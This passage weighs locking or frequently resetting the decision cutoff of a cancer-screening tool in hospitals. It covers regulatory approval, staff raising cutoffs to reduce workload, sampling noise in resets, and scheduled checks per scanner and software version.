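The case for one locked cutoff is that everyone knows which setting they are using. Published results and the regulator's authorisation apply to a particular setting, and hospitals can compare their results directly. Frequent resetting also lets staff raise the cutoff whenever the workload becomes uncomfortable, which reduces alerts at once but leads to missed disease that is discovered only much later.

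Resetting the cutoff also adds random error. Suppose the service with 26 cancers a quarter resets its cutoff every quarter to the third-lowest cancer score. Even if nothing about its patients or scanners changes, the true sensitivity will vary between about 75% and 98% from quarter to quarter. In that case, keeping a good cutoff would serve those women better.

A hospital can check its cutoffs often without resetting them often. It can keep a locked cutoff for each scanner and software version, check it on a schedule and after every recorded change, and reset it only when the evidence of a shift is stronger than the noise in a new tuning sample. A small clinic will rarely have enough cases of its own to justify a reset, and has to rely on the manufacturer or on data pooled with similar sites.
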